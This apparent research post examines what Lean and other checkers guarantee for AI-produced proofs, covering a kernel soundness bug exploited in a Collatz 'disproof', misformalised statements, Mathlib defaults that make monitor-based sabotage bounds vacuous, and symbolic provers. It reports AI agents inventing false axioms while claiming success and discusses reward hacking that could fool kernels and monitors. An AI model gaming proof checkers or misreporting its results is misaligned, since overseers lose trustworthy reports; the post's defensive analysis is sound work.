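The certified theorem lets Wentworth and Lorell apply their translation theorem, which covers deterministic natural latents, whenever they find a stochastic one. This was their main reason for wanting the result. Suppose Alice has a stochastic natural latent with a total error of 0.01 bits. With C = 7, there is a deterministic latent with a total error of at most 0.07 bits, so Bob's latent determines it to within 0.07 bits plus Bob's own mediation error. With C = 1771, the 0.07 bits would become 17.7 bits, and the guarantee would be useful only for a latent that carries far more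 information than that.

Nobody needs to know how the proof works to use the theorem in this way. Further formal work doesn't require it either, since another Lean proof can import the theorem and rely only on its statement. In February 2026 Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician who is formalising the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, raised the general question in a Lean forum thread called *sloplib*. He asked what would be wrong with letting AI write whole areas of theory in Lean, even if the code was poor and the proofs ten times too long. The people who cut the constant from 1771 to 96 built on this kind of code.

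The proof helps less with finding the deterministic latent. In *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)*, Wentworth and Lorell explained that they had planned to look for stochastic natural latents in data, where they are relatively easy to detect, and then compute the deterministic ones. The theorem guarantees that a deterministic latent exists if a stochastic one does, but Lorell still wants a constructive proof, which would show how to build it. Trying every possibility works only for tiny examples. Two observables with two values each have 15 possible deterministic latents, but with three values each there are 21,147, and with four values each more than ten billion.

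The failed 2025 proof did at least suggest a way to get from a stochastic latent to a deterministic one, and its authors valued it partly for such insights. The mathematician David Bessis thinks mistakes in human proofs are usually contained and fixable, because the people who wrote them understood what they were doing. In *The fall of the theorem economy* (2026), he also argues that solving a famous conjecture used to be good evidence that someone had found a valuable new concept, and that AI proofs break this link. The natural latents case only partly supports these views. The 2025 proof was readable and its conclusion was true, but nobody could fix its central step. The 2026 proof is correct, though nobody has yet described a new concept that came from it.

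This is a loss for alignment research, because the theorem was meant to help explain how minds come to share concepts. In *The Plan* (2025), Wentworth expects that even if AI does some of the work, the main bottleneck will be human understanding, which people need to tell real progress from slop. Checking the proof in Lean made that distinction for this theorem, but it can't show whether natural latents are the right concept or whether a theorem about them is worth proving. One contributor, who had spent many tokens but little of their own time on the problem, did not think it was particularly important to the wider research programme.

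Understanding may still come later. In a LessWrong discussion of *The fall of the theorem economy*, one reader pointed out that knowing something is provable can help people find a more enlightening proof. After Lorell's announcement, people no longer had to divide their effort between proving the conjecture and refuting it. They also had a reason to keep lowering C further than practical use requires. If the true value is about 2, a proof that gives 500 probably includes steps that have little to do with why the theorem is true, and a proof that gives nearly the right value would likely have fewer of them. The researcher who had given up on Fable promised to spend as long as it takes to understand the proof once someone gets a small constant.

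## A false Collatz result that Lean accepted, and what a Lean check guarantees

Lorell could announce a theorem without having read its proof closely, because Lean had accepted the proof. Seventeen days earlier, on 25 July 2026, Ramana Kumar had published a Lean proof that the Collatz conjecture is false. Lean and a second, independently written checker both accepted that proof, but it was invalid.

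### From source text to kernel

*What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) defines a formal proof as one that has been checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. Such a proof is far too long to write by hand, so people and AI systems write a shorter source text, and Lean fills in the rest in a step called *elaboration*. In this step, Lean works out which number system each numeral belongs to and which library facts justify each step of the proof. It also runs *tactics*, small programs that search for pieces of the proof.

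Lean's elaborator produces a complete proof in a small core language, and the kernel checks that proof. The elaborator is large and complicated, but its mistakes can't make an invalid proof pass as long as the kernel works correctly.

They can still change what a theorem means. *ProofVMM* (Mickus and Petkevičius, 2026) describes a session in which an AI agent's code contained the expression 12^(1/7), with 12 marked as a real number. A reader would take this for the seventh root of 12, about 1.43, but Lean treated 1/7 as a division of natural numbers, which rounds down to 0. The elaborated version, which is all the kernel checks, therefore meant 12⁰ = 1.

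An unfinished proof can contain the word "sorry" in place of a missing piece, and Lean will compile it with a warning. "No sorry" therefore means that the author left no such gaps. A more thorough test is to have Lean print every axiom a theorem depends on, directly or through other theorems. This list includes any hidden "sorry".

Ordinary mathematics in Lean needs at most three standard axioms. One makes statements equal if each implies the other, one allows choosing an element from any non-empty collection, and one makes equivalent objects equal once they are grouped together. Any other axiom that a proof uses needs an explanation. It may be an assumption that the author never proved, or a sign that the proof relies on Lean's compiler as well as its kernel.

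The list of axioms a theorem depends on can change even when the theorem doesn't. Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved* reports a recheck of 26 Lean files behind the site's pages. Under the newest release of Lean, eight theorems depended on the axiom of choice, which the site had not listed for them. This was harmless because choice is one of Lean's three standard axioms.

### The Collatz "disproof"

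The Collatz conjecture is that repeatedly applying one rule to any positive whole number eventually gives 1. The rule is to halve the number if it is even, and to triple it and add one if it is odd. Starting from 6, this gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1.

Kumar produced his "disproof" with AI assistance, and it contained no "sorry". It relied on a *soundness bug*, an error that makes a kernel accept invalid proofs. With such a bug, one can prove False, a statement that is never true and from which every other statement follows. The same bug could have produced a proof that the conjecture is true, so the episode is not evidence for or against it.

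Both Claude and the people who reviewed the proof could tell that it was illegitimate. On 28 July Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a short proof of False and reported the bug. *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026), written by Lean's creator, gives the developers' account. The kernel had skipped a check on one complicated kind of data type. The developers pushed a fix within an hour of the report and released a corrected version of Lean the same day.

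De Moura stresses that this was a programming error and not a flaw in Lean's logic. A flaw in the logic would affect every correct implementation, whereas a programming error affects only the kernels that share it. One alternative kernel, lean4lean, did share it, because its developers had copied the official kernel's treatment of these data types. Another, nanoda, made the check that the official kernel lacked. But Kumar's proof had passed a version of nanoda that was a week out of date, with an unrelated bug that its developer had just fixed. Kumar believes the timing was a coincidence, but can't rule out that the AI model had seen the report of the nanoda bug.

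Paulson (2026), in *Why is it all in the kernel?*, wrote that he knew of no case in which a second checker had caught a soundness error that got past a proof assistant's kernel. He compared second checkers to a spare car that you tow everywhere and that then breaks down too. De Moura replied that second checkers still work, because it took two different bugs to fool both programs, but that users need current versions of both.

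Paulson's record is weaker evidence against using a second checker than it seems, because people had found very few soundness bugs in Lean before 2026, so a second checker had few chances to catch one. How much protection it gives depends on where the error comes from. An honest mistake is very unlikely to hit a bug in both programs by accident, but Kumar's proof was built to get past both. As with the two monitors, one can't multiply the failure rates to get the chance that both fail when the same adversary is looking for a weakness in each.

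### Comparator, extra kernels and verified kernels

The Comparator tool, which Gillen used on the natural latents theorem, starts from a trusted file containing the statement and its definitions. It builds the untrusted proof in a sandbox and exports the result as plain data. It then checks that the statement and definitions match the trusted file and that the proof uses only permitted axioms, and has the kernel recheck the proof. This protects against code that tampers with Lean while the file compiles. According to Lean (2026), a soundness bug that Patrick Hulin had found a week earlier with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol could not get past Comparator. The Collatz bug could get past it, according to the release notes from Lean (2026), because the fault was in the kernel that Comparator relied on.

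Lean's developers responded by making extra kernels easier to use. Since October 2026, users have been able to recheck a project with the official kernel and four others by running one command (de Moura, 2026, *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*). One of them, con-leche, comes with a proof that everything it accepts has a model in set theory, so it can't accept a proof of False unless that set theory is inconsistent. Claude wrote the kernel and the proof under Breitner's close supervision. Con-leche checks the whole of Mathlib, Lean's main mathematical library, in about 100 seconds.

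Relying on con-leche still requires trusting the official kernel, which checked its consistency proof, and the compiler, where a bug could make the running program differ from the one in the proof. To reduce the compiler risk, Breitner used AI to translate con-leche into Rust and then proved that the translation follows the same algorithm. A compiler bug would now go unnoticed only if it occurred in both languages. De Moura warns that rechecking does not yet scale to the largest projects, one of which has more than 50 million lines.

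So far the threat has come from people. In December 2026, Breitner wrote that he had not seen any AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean without being explicitly told to.

### A bet on whether experts would notice

After the Collatz episode, a researcher in formal methods and security bet a Lean developer at the Mathlib Initiative $256 that the problem would get worse. The researcher wins if, within a year, someone posts an AI-generated Lean proof of a significant result that passes Comparator, at least two experienced Lean programmers examine it, and its flaw still takes 48 hours or more to discover. The flaw can be a soundness bug or a subtly wrong statement.

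The researcher argues that proof assistants make attractive training environments because companies can automatically reward a model for every proof the assistant accepts. But this kind of training has repeatedly produced models that find ways to get the reward without doing the task. A model that learns to defeat both the kernel and the company's monitoring could also be good at fooling human experts. Kumar's proof did not fool reviewers, but the researcher expects future false proofs to be harder to detect.

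The Lean developer also expects more soundness bugs and more cheating, but doubts that a cheating proof would go undetected under close inspection. Code that interferes with Lean's normal operation is easy to notice. The exported proof is only data, so experts can examine it with many tools without running anything the AI wrote. A trick that gets past the kernel is likely to cause a visible problem in at least one of those tools.

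These arguments mostly concern bugs, and the developer admits having thought less about formal statements that don't match the intended claim. Inspecting the proof does little to catch such a mismatch, because the proof can still be valid.

### Valid proofs of the wrong statement

Misformalisation is much more common than a faulty kernel. Some cases are harmless because the mistake makes the statement false, and a sound kernel will reject any proof of a false statement. On Xena, Buzzard gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right but is false, because Lean's natural numbers include 0 and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. In July 2025 someone announced a 140-line Lean proof of the Collatz conjecture. Within six minutes, a member of the Lean community (2025) pointed out that the statement did not exclude zero, and the sequence starting from zero never reaches 1.

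The dangerous mistakes make a statement *easier* to prove. Karazoupis (2026), in *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, deliberately made one in a version of Goldbach's conjecture, which says that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. Instead of requiring the two primes to add up to the even number, his version required their sum minus that number to be 0. In Lean, subtraction of natural numbers never goes below 0, so 6 − 20 is 0, and the primes 3 and 3 count as a solution for 20. They also count for every other even number from 6 upwards. Six kernels accepted the proof, correctly, because it was a valid proof of the altered statement.

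Extra assumptions have a similar effect, and Gillen had seen AI systems add them. In an example from Mickus and Petkevičius, the inequality √(ab) ≤ (a + b)/2 holds for all nonnegative a and b, but an agent assumes that both are at least 1. If the added assumptions contradict each other, the theorem covers no cases, and any conclusion follows.

An agent can also assume a statement it can't prove by declaring it an axiom. *An AI Approach to Verified Production Cryptographic Libraries* (Sun, Fong and colleagues, 2026) reports an early attempt to verify a widely used cryptography library with Verus, a proof checker for Rust code. The agent reported success on 97.1% of the conditions it had to prove. A manual audit found that 11 of its proofs relied on axioms it had invented, 10 of which were false for some inputs. Another five proofs had broken other parts of the project.

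The researchers told the agent not to add axioms, but only in its instructions. They also told it not to change the specification it was proving, and a program enforced that rule after every round. The agent never got around the enforced rule in 451 rounds. The same model, starting afresh, found and proved correct versions of all 11 claims for $45, so lack of ability was not the main problem. In Lean, printing the axioms would have exposed the invented ones, but not the assumption that a and b are at least 1, because that is part of the statement.

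### Default values in probability

In Lean, every function has to return a value for every input of the right type, so Mathlib gives undefined expressions a default value, usually 0. With x/0 = 0, users can write a fraction without first proving that its denominator is non-zero, and many identities still hold. For instance, P(A | B) P(B) = P(A and B) is still true when P(B) = 0, because both sides are 0.

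Mathlib's definitions have the following consequences for probability:

| Expression | In a textbook | In Mathlib |
|---|---|---|
| P(A \| B) when P(B) = 0 | undefined | 0 |
| Expectation of a real variable with no finite mean | infinite or undefined | 0 |
| Variance of a real variable when it is infinite | infinite | 0 |
| KL divergence when it is infinite | infinite | infinite, but 0 after conversion to a real number |

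Since most safety claims are upper bounds, a default of 0 is the worst possible value. Suppose a monitor gives every action of an AI system a suspicion score S, which can be any real number between 0 and 1. Someone wants to prove that sabotage is unlikely whatever the score:

P(sabotage | S = s) ≤ 0.01 for every s.

If S has a continuous distribution, each exact score has probability zero. Under Mathlib's basic definition of conditional probability, the left side is therefore 0 for every s, and the theorem is trivially true, even for a system that sabotages everything. The proof would need no "sorry" and no unusual axioms, and every kernel would accept it.

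A good test is to try to prove the opposite. Here one can prove just as easily that P(no sabotage | S = s) ≤ 0.01. But P(sabotage | S = s) and P(no sabotage | S = s) should add up to 1, so something must be wrong with the statement.

An agent might try to repair the theorem by assuming that every score between 0 and 1 has positive probability. No distribution satisfies this assumption, because there are uncountably many such scores and at most countably many of them can have positive probability. The repaired theorem is therefore vacuously true.

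Expectations can fail in the same way. Suppose the harm from an accident is 2 with probability 1/2, 4 with probability 1/4, 8 with probability 1/8 and so on. Each term adds 1 to the expected harm, so the expected harm is infinite. Mathlib's real-valued expectation is 0 in this case, so "the expected harm is at most 1" is a theorem. To avoid this, the statement should also include the claim that the expectation exists, or use Mathlib's integral for non-negative quantities, which can be infinite.

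The case in the last row of the table is especially dangerous. Suppose a theorem bounds the KL divergence of a model's behaviour in deployment from its behaviour in testing. The divergence is infinite if the model does something in deployment that has probability zero in testing, which the theorem should rule out. Mathlib's definition correctly gives infinity here. But if the author converts the divergence to a real number to make the algebra easier, infinity becomes 0 and the bound holds.

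The natural latents theorem mostly avoids these problems because its observables have finitely many values, which keeps the errors finite. Its averages also give no weight to conditions with probability zero.

### Conditional independence and Markov kernels in Mathlib

Mathlib also has the tools to state the claim about the monitor properly. A *Markov kernel* (unrelated to Lean's kernel) assigns a probability distribution over one variable to each value of another, as P(y | x) does. The intended theorem is that the probability of sabotage given the score s, as defined by a Markov kernel, is at most 0.01 for *almost every* s, meaning that the exceptions have total probability zero. The theorem is limited to almost every s because the kernel's value at a single score of probability zero is arbitrary.

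By 2025, Mathlib covered Markov kernels well. Users could chain them, combine them with a starting distribution to get a joint distribution, split a joint distribution back into its parts, and reverse a kernel by Bayes' rule. They could also build an infinite random process from a rule for each next step, which is useful for modelling an agent that acts repeatedly.

The library defined conditional independence for events, random variables and families of either. It used a general form of the usual product rule that has to hold almost everywhere, which avoids the default for conditions with probability zero. The definition requires a *standard Borel* space, a technical condition that finite sets, the real numbers and sequences of real numbers meet.

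Mathlib's coverage was less complete for the quantities that alignment theorists often use. In 2025 it had KL divergence, but entropy and mutual information for random variables were in a separate Lean project on the polynomial Freiman–Ruzsa conjecture in combinatorics. An agent that can't find a definition in Mathlib may write its own, and someone has to check that definition before relying on a theorem that uses it.

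### How often the formal statement is right

In *Turing Agent*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured how well AI agents translate theorems into Lean, using 143 theorems from recent papers in theoretical computer science (Formal TCS Bench). With the model DeepSeek-V4-Pro, their system wrote 142 statements that compiled, but only 88 of these (62% of all the theorems) also had the right meaning. With GLM-5.3, 139 compiled and 82 (57%) were right. Claude Code, a general coding tool, got only 29% right with DeepSeek-V4-Pro and 41% with GLM-5.3.

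Both models are open-weight, so the strongest closed models might do better. Another model, GPT-6.1 Sol, judged whether the formal statements were faithful. Mickus and Petkevičius cite a study in which the related GPT-6 Sol never approved a weakened statement but recognised only 52.4% of the correct ones. If GPT-6.1 Sol is as strict, the true share of faithful statements could be higher. In the same study, Gemini 3.8 Flash was too lenient, and 17.9% of its judgements that a result had been formalised were wrong.

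When Chen and colleagues supplied the formal statement, their system proved about 83% of 248 theorems, many of them about entropy or statistical testing. The two sets of theorems differ, and the system had helpful lemmas for the second, so the percentages are not directly comparable. They still suggest that writing the right statement is at least as hard as proving it.

One of the paper's showcase results illustrates the problem. The original question was about number systems that wrap around, such as arithmetic modulo a prime, but the system proved the corresponding theorem for number systems that don't, such as the rational numbers. Chen and colleagues say so in the detailed account, but in the abstract they report only that the system completed three unresolved tasks.

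Mickus and Petkevičius found similar gaps in a collaborative project to multiply very large integers faster. Five of its ten goals were labelled "Proved", but only three of these had full proofs of the intended claim. The other two had proofs only for special cases with fixed numbers. In a separate session, Lean accepted all 21 theorems that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash proved while working towards one of the open goals, but none helped to close it. One person audited this one project, so the proportions may not hold elsewhere.

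Buzzard's post on Xena lists four questions to ask when someone says Lean has checked a proof. Does the formal statement match the informal one? Does the code compile? Does it use only the permitted axioms? Does an independent kernel also accept the proof? When he wrote in November 2026, nobody had yet answered all four for many of the papers in OpenAI's October release, though he had no reason to expect failures.

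Artificial Wasteland asked the same questions about its 26 files. Six kernels accepted every file, but thirteen statements on the site's pages claimed more than the files proved. Another kernel would not have caught these mistakes, because they were in the English text. The author has since corrected them.

### Is an AI proof harder to check than a human one?

Tanswell and Berg (2025), in *The Philosophical Prospects of Large Language Models in the Future of Mathematics*, argue that it is. They borrow the term *reverse centaur* from the writer Cory Doctorow. A centaur is a person helped by a machine, while in a reverse centaur the machine does the creative work and the person watches for errors. People are bad at this, and they get worse as errors become rarer and attention drifts.

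The way mathematicians check each other's work depends on the author being human. They look at the overall idea and the places where people usually slip, and they assume that the author was competent and wrote in good faith. A language model can make a mistake anywhere, even in a routine passage that no competent mathematician would get wrong, and its fluent style still makes the work look careful.

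Tanswell and Berg don't think formalisation solves this. If a language model translates the proof into Lean, someone has to check the translation, and formal proofs are hard to read, so that person is a reverse centaur again. They also argue that a model's past reliability can't guarantee that it will use a concept correctly in a new case.

*Asking the Right Question* replies to this by arguing that a person needs to understand only the statement, definitions and assumptions. The kernel checks the rest, and fatigue doesn't affect it. The people who certified the proof of the Riemann hypothesis confirmed that the statement matched the one already in Mathlib and left the proof to independent kernels.

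This answers the argument about vigilance, at least for the proof itself. Tanswell and Berg could still object that trust in a program gives very strong evidence but not proper *mathematical* justification, a distinction they also draw for other computer proofs. But someone deciding whether to rely on a safety theorem mainly needs to know how likely it is to be wrong.

The reply does not cover a written proof that accompanies the Lean code. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, show that the Lean proof behind OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result does not correspond to the argument in the accompanying paper. Lean's check supports the theorem in the code, but anyone who wants to reuse a step from that paper has to check the step separately. They also prove that no algorithm can translate every mathematical text faithfully. This is a worst-case result, and a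 person can still compare one short statement with its translation.

Some statements are long, however. Buzzard mentions a formal statement of the Hodge conjecture that needs more than 10,000 lines of definitions and supporting code beyond Mathlib. The company Axiom's AI system has also proved the classification of finite simple groups in Lean. About 5,600 lines of AI-written definitions determine what the theorem means, and Buzzard had met nobody who claimed to have checked the most intricate ones. He considers the existence of the proof by far the strongest evidence that the statement is right.

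That makes sense for a classification, because if one definition were wrong, the claim that the list of groups is complete would probably be false, and so impossible to prove. It is much weaker evidence for an upper bound on the probability of a catastrophe. If a definition mistakenly makes that probability 0, the bound becomes easier to prove.

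## A published probability bound refuted by exact calculation: symbolic checkers and their limits

A program can check some claims about probability without a proof assistant, by counting every case. *MechMath Agent Team* (Cao, Qiu and colleagues, July 2026) describes how a team of AI agents checked a lemma published in 2020 this way. According to the lemma, a certain event has a probability of at least 3/4. For one input, the agents counted the cases and got 7495/30182, or about 0.25.

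### The lemma and its flaw

A sparse polynomial has few terms for its degree, like X^1000000 − 3X² + 1. Multiplying two of them is awkward because nobody knows in advance how many terms the product will have. If each has 1,000 terms, the product can have as few as two terms or as many as a million. Giorgi, Grenet and Perret du Cray (2020), in *Essentially Optimal Sparse Polynomial Multiplication*, presented an algorithm whose running time was supposed to grow almost in proportion to the combined size of the input and output. This would have solved an open problem.

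To multiply F and G, the algorithm draws a random prime p from a certain range and replaces every exponent with its remainder after division by p. It multiplies the resulting polynomials, F_p and G_p, and then reduces the exponents of the product in the same way. The running time depends on the number of terms in F_pG_p before this last reduction. (A similar product involving derivatives also affects the running time, but it never has more terms than F_pG_p in the example below.) According to the lemma, F_pG_p has no more terms than FG with probability at least 1 − μ/2, where μ is a user-chosen error rate. For μ = 1/2, the bound is 3/4.

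The proof correctly assumes that, for any fixed polynomial, most primes p in the range give all the exponents different remainders on division by p. Two exponents have the same remainder only if p divides their difference, and that difference has few prime divisors in the range. Giorgi and colleagues applied this fact to F_pG_p (strictly, to a version with every coefficient set to 1). But the algorithm builds F_pG_p from p after drawing the prime. The exponents of F_pG_p are sums of two remainders, so two of them can differ by exactly p, whichever prime was drawn, and the result for fixed polynomials doesn't apply.

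### One input and 30,182 primes

The counterexample appears in full in Huang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Quasi-linear Time Multiplication of Sparse Polynomials with Integer Coefficients*. With N = 10²⁰, let

F = (1 − X^N)⁴ and G = (1 + X^N)⁴, so that FG = (1 − X^(2N))⁴.

All three have five terms. For this input and μ = 1/2, the algorithm draws p from the primes between 401,093 and 802,185. One of them is 401,101, for which N leaves the remainder 277,939 and the intermediate product is

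1 − 16X^63230 + 12X^154777 + 6X^309554 + 12X^464331 − 16X^555878 + X^619108.

It has seven terms instead of five. In FG, the terms with coefficients 12 and −16 combine in pairs to give −4. Here the exponents in each pair, such as 154,777 and 555,878, differ by p. The final reduction combines them again, but the algorithm has to handle seven terms before then.

The range contains 30,182 primes, and the agents tried them all:

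| Terms in the intermediate product | Number of primes | Number expected if remainders were evenly spread |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 7,495 | 7,546 |
| 7 | 17,698 | 17,606 |
| 8 | 4,989 | 5,030 |

The last column comes from a short case analysis of the remainder when N is divided by p. No terms split if the remainder is below a quarter of p. There are eight terms if it is between a half and two thirds of p, and seven otherwise. So the result of about one in four is not specific to this N. An N of one million would also give a probability of roughly a quarter, though Cao and colleagues stress the astronomical scale of the example.

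Finding the counterexample took several agents. One traced the earlier theorems behind the algorithm while another examined the definitions, and they found the faulty lemma. A third looked for an input that would break the lemma, and a fourth enumerated the primes in Python. Checking the counterexample is far easier. A reader must confirm that the polynomials, the range and the count of terms match the lemma, then run a loop over the primes. Huang and colleagues published a program for this, but a reader can also write one in a few lines and so doesn't need to trust the agents.

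The example refutes the lemma and so invalidates the published proof that the algorithm is fast. It doesn't affect the separate argument that the algorithm returns the right product. It also doesn't show on its own that the algorithm is slow, because eight terms are fewer than twice five, and even doubling the number of terms would hardly affect the speed.

Another example from the 2020 paper is worse for the algorithm if we replace X with X^N. It multiplies a polynomial with T terms by one with 2T terms, and everything cancels except two terms. For about half of the primes, at least about a quarter of these cancellations fail in the intermediate product, leaving roughly T²/2 or more terms that the algorithm as written would have to compute.

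Huang and colleagues then solved the original problem with a different algorithm, and this part is harder to check. Cao and colleagues write that Lean checked the new proof, but Huang and colleagues describe a narrower check. The Lean code covers the case where the number of terms in the product is known beforehand, and leaves out the step that verifies a guess when the number isn't known. It also treats the main results from earlier papers as axioms.

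The agents also made a mistake of their own. They treated m log n as nearly proportional to m, which is wrong when n can be enormously larger than m. A human mathematician caught the mistake.

### Enumerating a distribution

The same method works for any probability distribution with finitely many outcomes. A program can store each outcome's probability as an exact fraction and add the fractions needed to settle any claim about conditional probability or independence in that distribution. Exact fractions avoid the rounding that made real counterexamples to the first natural latents theorem look like numerical noise. Listing cases can also give lower bounds on the constant in the later theorem.

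The amount of computation grows quickly with the number of variables, because 30 yes-or-no variables already have more than a billion joint outcomes. A bigger limitation is that a table of probabilities describes one distribution, while a derivation usually relies on rules meant to hold for every distribution.

### A true rule and a false one

Suppose a model is or isn't sabotaging a project, and call this X. Its first log, Y, carries no information about X. Its second log, W, adds none for someone who has read the first. Do the two logs together say nothing about sabotage? They do say nothing, and the reason is the chain rule for mutual information, here with a background variable Z:

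I(X;Y | Z) + I(X;W | Y,Z) = I(X;Y,W | Z).

To check it, write each term on the left as a combination of joint entropies:

I(X;Y | Z) = H(X,Z) + H(Y,Z) − H(X,Y,Z) − H(Z)

I(X;W | Y,Z) = H(X,Y,Z) + H(Y,W,Z) − H(X,Y,W,Z) − H(Y,Z)

When we add the two lines, H(Y,Z) and H(X,Y,Z) cancel, leaving I(X;Y,W | Z). If both terms on the left are zero, so is the right side. The rule also holds approximately when the terms are small, since 0.01 bits in each gives 0.02 bits in total.

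Mutual information is never negative, so the converse holds too. If X is independent of the pair (Y,W) given Z, then it is independent of Y given Z, and of W given Y and Z. Together with symmetry (if X is independent of Y, then Y is independent of X), these rules make up the *semi-graphoid axioms*, which Judea Pearl and Azaria Paz proposed in the 1980s as a foundation for reasoning about independence.

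The two coins and their xor do not violate the rule. If X is the xor, the second term is one bit instead of zero, so the rule does not apply.

Now suppose an auditor compares two deception detectors. The first adds nothing for someone who has the second detector's reading, and the second adds nothing for someone who has the first's. It is tempting to conclude that neither detector is any use:

if I(X;Y | Z) = 0 and I(X;Z | Y) = 0, then I(X;Y,Z) = 0.

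This rule is false, although it looks much like the last one. Let X, Y and Z all be the same fair coin toss. Anyone who knows Z already knows X, so Y adds nothing, and the same is true with Y and Z swapped. But Y and Z together determine X, so I(X;Y,Z) is one bit. Similarly, the auditor's two detectors may each add nothing to the other because both are perfect.

The rule does hold if every combination of values has positive probability. The first assumption then gives P(x | y,z) = P(x | z), and the second gives P(x | y,z) = P(x | y). So P(x | y) = P(x | z) for every pair of values y and z that can occur together. If all pairs can occur, fixing y and varying z shows that P(x | z) is the same for every z. X is therefore independent of both. With the single coin, Y = heads never occurs with Z = tails, so the equality doesn't connect the probabilities for heads to those for tails.

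A derivation that uses this rule should therefore state the positivity condition, but the rule is fragile even when that condition holds. Suppose Y and Z are copies of the coin X, each independently wrong one time in a thousand. All eight combinations of values are possible, so the condition is met. I(X;Y | Z) and I(X;Z | Y) are each about 0.009 bits, but Y and Z together still carry 0.998 bits about X. As the copies become more accurate, the two conditional values approach zero while the joint information approaches one bit, so small errors in the rule's assumptions do not guarantee a small error in its conclusion.

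### Proving inequalities by linear programming

Cancelling entropies by hand gets tedious with more than a few variables, but a program can do it. The Information Theoretic Inequality Prover (ITIP) and its successors treat joint entropies as unknowns. Three variables have seven, from H(X) to H(X,Y,Z), and every mutual information can be written by adding and subtracting these entropies.

No real distribution gives a negative entropy or mutual information, which limits what the unknowns can be. Guo, Yeung and Gao (2024), in *Proving Information Inequalities by Gaussian Elimination*, explain that for n variables all these limits follow from two kinds of *elemental inequality*:

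- the entropy of one variable given all the others is at least zero
- the mutual information of two variables given any set of the others is at least zero.

There are 9 elemental inequalities for three variables, 28 for four and 11,530 for ten. Assumptions such as I(X;Y | Z) = 0 become linear equations in the same unknowns.

To prove that a combination of entropies is never negative, the program minimises it under these constraints. This minimisation is a linear program, a standard kind of optimisation problem. If the minimum is zero, the inequality holds for every distribution that meets the assumptions. Inequalities that follow from the elemental ones in this way are called *Shannon-type*. The method is complete for them, meaning that the minimum is zero exactly when the inequality is Shannon-type under the given assumptions.

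A successful run can also produce a certificate. Let X be whether a model is deceptive, Y a transcript of its behaviour and Z a summary that someone wrote from the transcript alone. The summary can't carry more information about deception than the transcript does, because

I(X;Y) − I(X;Z) = I(X;Y | Z) − I(X;Z | Y).

The last term is zero by assumption, since the summary adds nothing to the transcript, and the term before it can't be negative. A reader who distrusts the program can write both sides out as entropies and see that they match. In general, the certificate is a list of elemental inequalities, with non-negative weights, whose weighted sum is the inequality being proved, apart from terms that the assumptions set to zero.

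Most of these programs use ordinary numerical solvers, which can make rounding errors. Guo and colleagues avoid these errors with exact symbolic elimination, which often finishes the proof without solving a linear program and otherwise leaves a smaller one to solve.

Many theorems, including the natural latents theorem, also state that some further variable exists. Li's PSITIP program, described in *An Automated Theorem Proving Framework for Information-Theoretic Results* (2021), handles such theorems by searching for a suitable variable. It proved 32 of the 56 theorems in the first 14 chapters of a textbook on network information theory. Sixteen of the others concern Gaussian variables, which PSITIP was not designed to handle.

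### Solvers that answer with a counterexample

A different kind of checker, an SMT solver, takes a logical formula about numbers and looks for values that make it true. To prove that a condition holds everywhere, one asks the solver for a point where it fails. There are four possible outcomes:

- *unsat*: no such point exists, so the condition holds.
- *sat*: the solver has found one, and anyone can check it by substitution.
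- *δ-sat*: a slightly loosened version of the question has a solution. The original may or may not have one.
- a timeout.

In October, Cao, Song and colleagues (2026), in *LLM2Cert*, combined such solvers with a language model and Lean to check whether moving systems, such as robots and vehicles, stay stable or avoid unsafe states. For each system, the language model proposes a function that would prove stability or safety if the function met certain conditions. The solvers or Lean check those conditions.

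One of their examples is a system that starts within 0.6 of the origin of a plane and must never enter a disc of radius 1 around the point (2, 2). The model proposed a rule for controlling the system and the function 1 − x₁² − x₂², which is positive inside the unit circle and negative outside it. Solvers confirmed three conditions: the control stays within its limits, the function is nonnegative throughout the starting region, and it is negative throughout the unsafe disc.

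The fourth condition is that the system always moves inwards on the unit circle, so it can never leave. This condition involves a cosine on an unbounded domain, and the only suitable solver timed out after 30 seconds. Lean accepted the model's third attempt at a proof.

LLM2Cert verified 81 of the 105 systems in a benchmark. It verified 57 without Lean and 60 without the solvers. The 81 successes involved 296 conditions, of which the solvers settled 253 and Lean 43. When the proposals were made without feedback from the checkers, only 63 systems passed.

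A solver's counterexample can be checked directly, but LLM2Cert accepts "unsat" without a supporting proof, so the results for those 253 conditions depend on the solvers being correct.

Five earlier methods had verified 19 of the 51 systems that at least one of them could handle. They did so by their own standards, which sometimes allowed a small tolerance or left out the area around the origin. Only 11 of those 19 results passed under exact conditions. Of the other eight, four ended in δ-sat, which leaves them undecided.

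None of the 105 tasks is about probability. But the approach could carry over to variables with a fixed number of values, because independence is then a set of equations between products of probabilities:

P(x,y,z) P(z) = P(x,z) P(y,z).

A solver for polynomial equations can look for a distribution that satisfies a derivation's assumptions but violates its conclusion. If it finds one, the derivation is wrong, and the distribution shows why.

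### True inequalities that ITIP cannot prove

An inequality that ITIP fails to prove may still be true. ITIP's linear program covers every set of numbers that satisfies the elemental inequalities, including some that are not the entropies of any distribution.

Here is one for four variables. Let each variable have 2 bits of entropy and each pair 3 bits, except that A and B together have 4. Let every triple, and all four variables together, have 4 bits. These numbers satisfy all 28 elemental inequalities. But in the late 1990s Zhen Zhang and Raymond Yeung proved that any four random variables with finite entropy satisfy

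2 I(C;D) ≤ I(A;B) + I(A;C,D) + 3 I(C;D | A) + I(C;D | B).

With the numbers above, the left side is 2 and the right side is 0 + 1 + 0 + 0 = 1. So no four variables have these entropies, or even come arbitrarily close to them. ITIP can't rule these numbers out because it uses only the elemental inequalities. If someone asks it to prove Zhang and Yeung's inequality, it will find this impossible set of numbers and report failure.

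AITIP, one of ITIP's successors, gives hints for building a counterexample when a proof fails, but someone still has to construct an actual distribution that violates the inequality before treating it as refuted. This is easy for the auditor's false rule, because setting all seven entropies to one bit satisfies the linear program's constraints, and three copies of the same fair coin flip have exactly those entropies.

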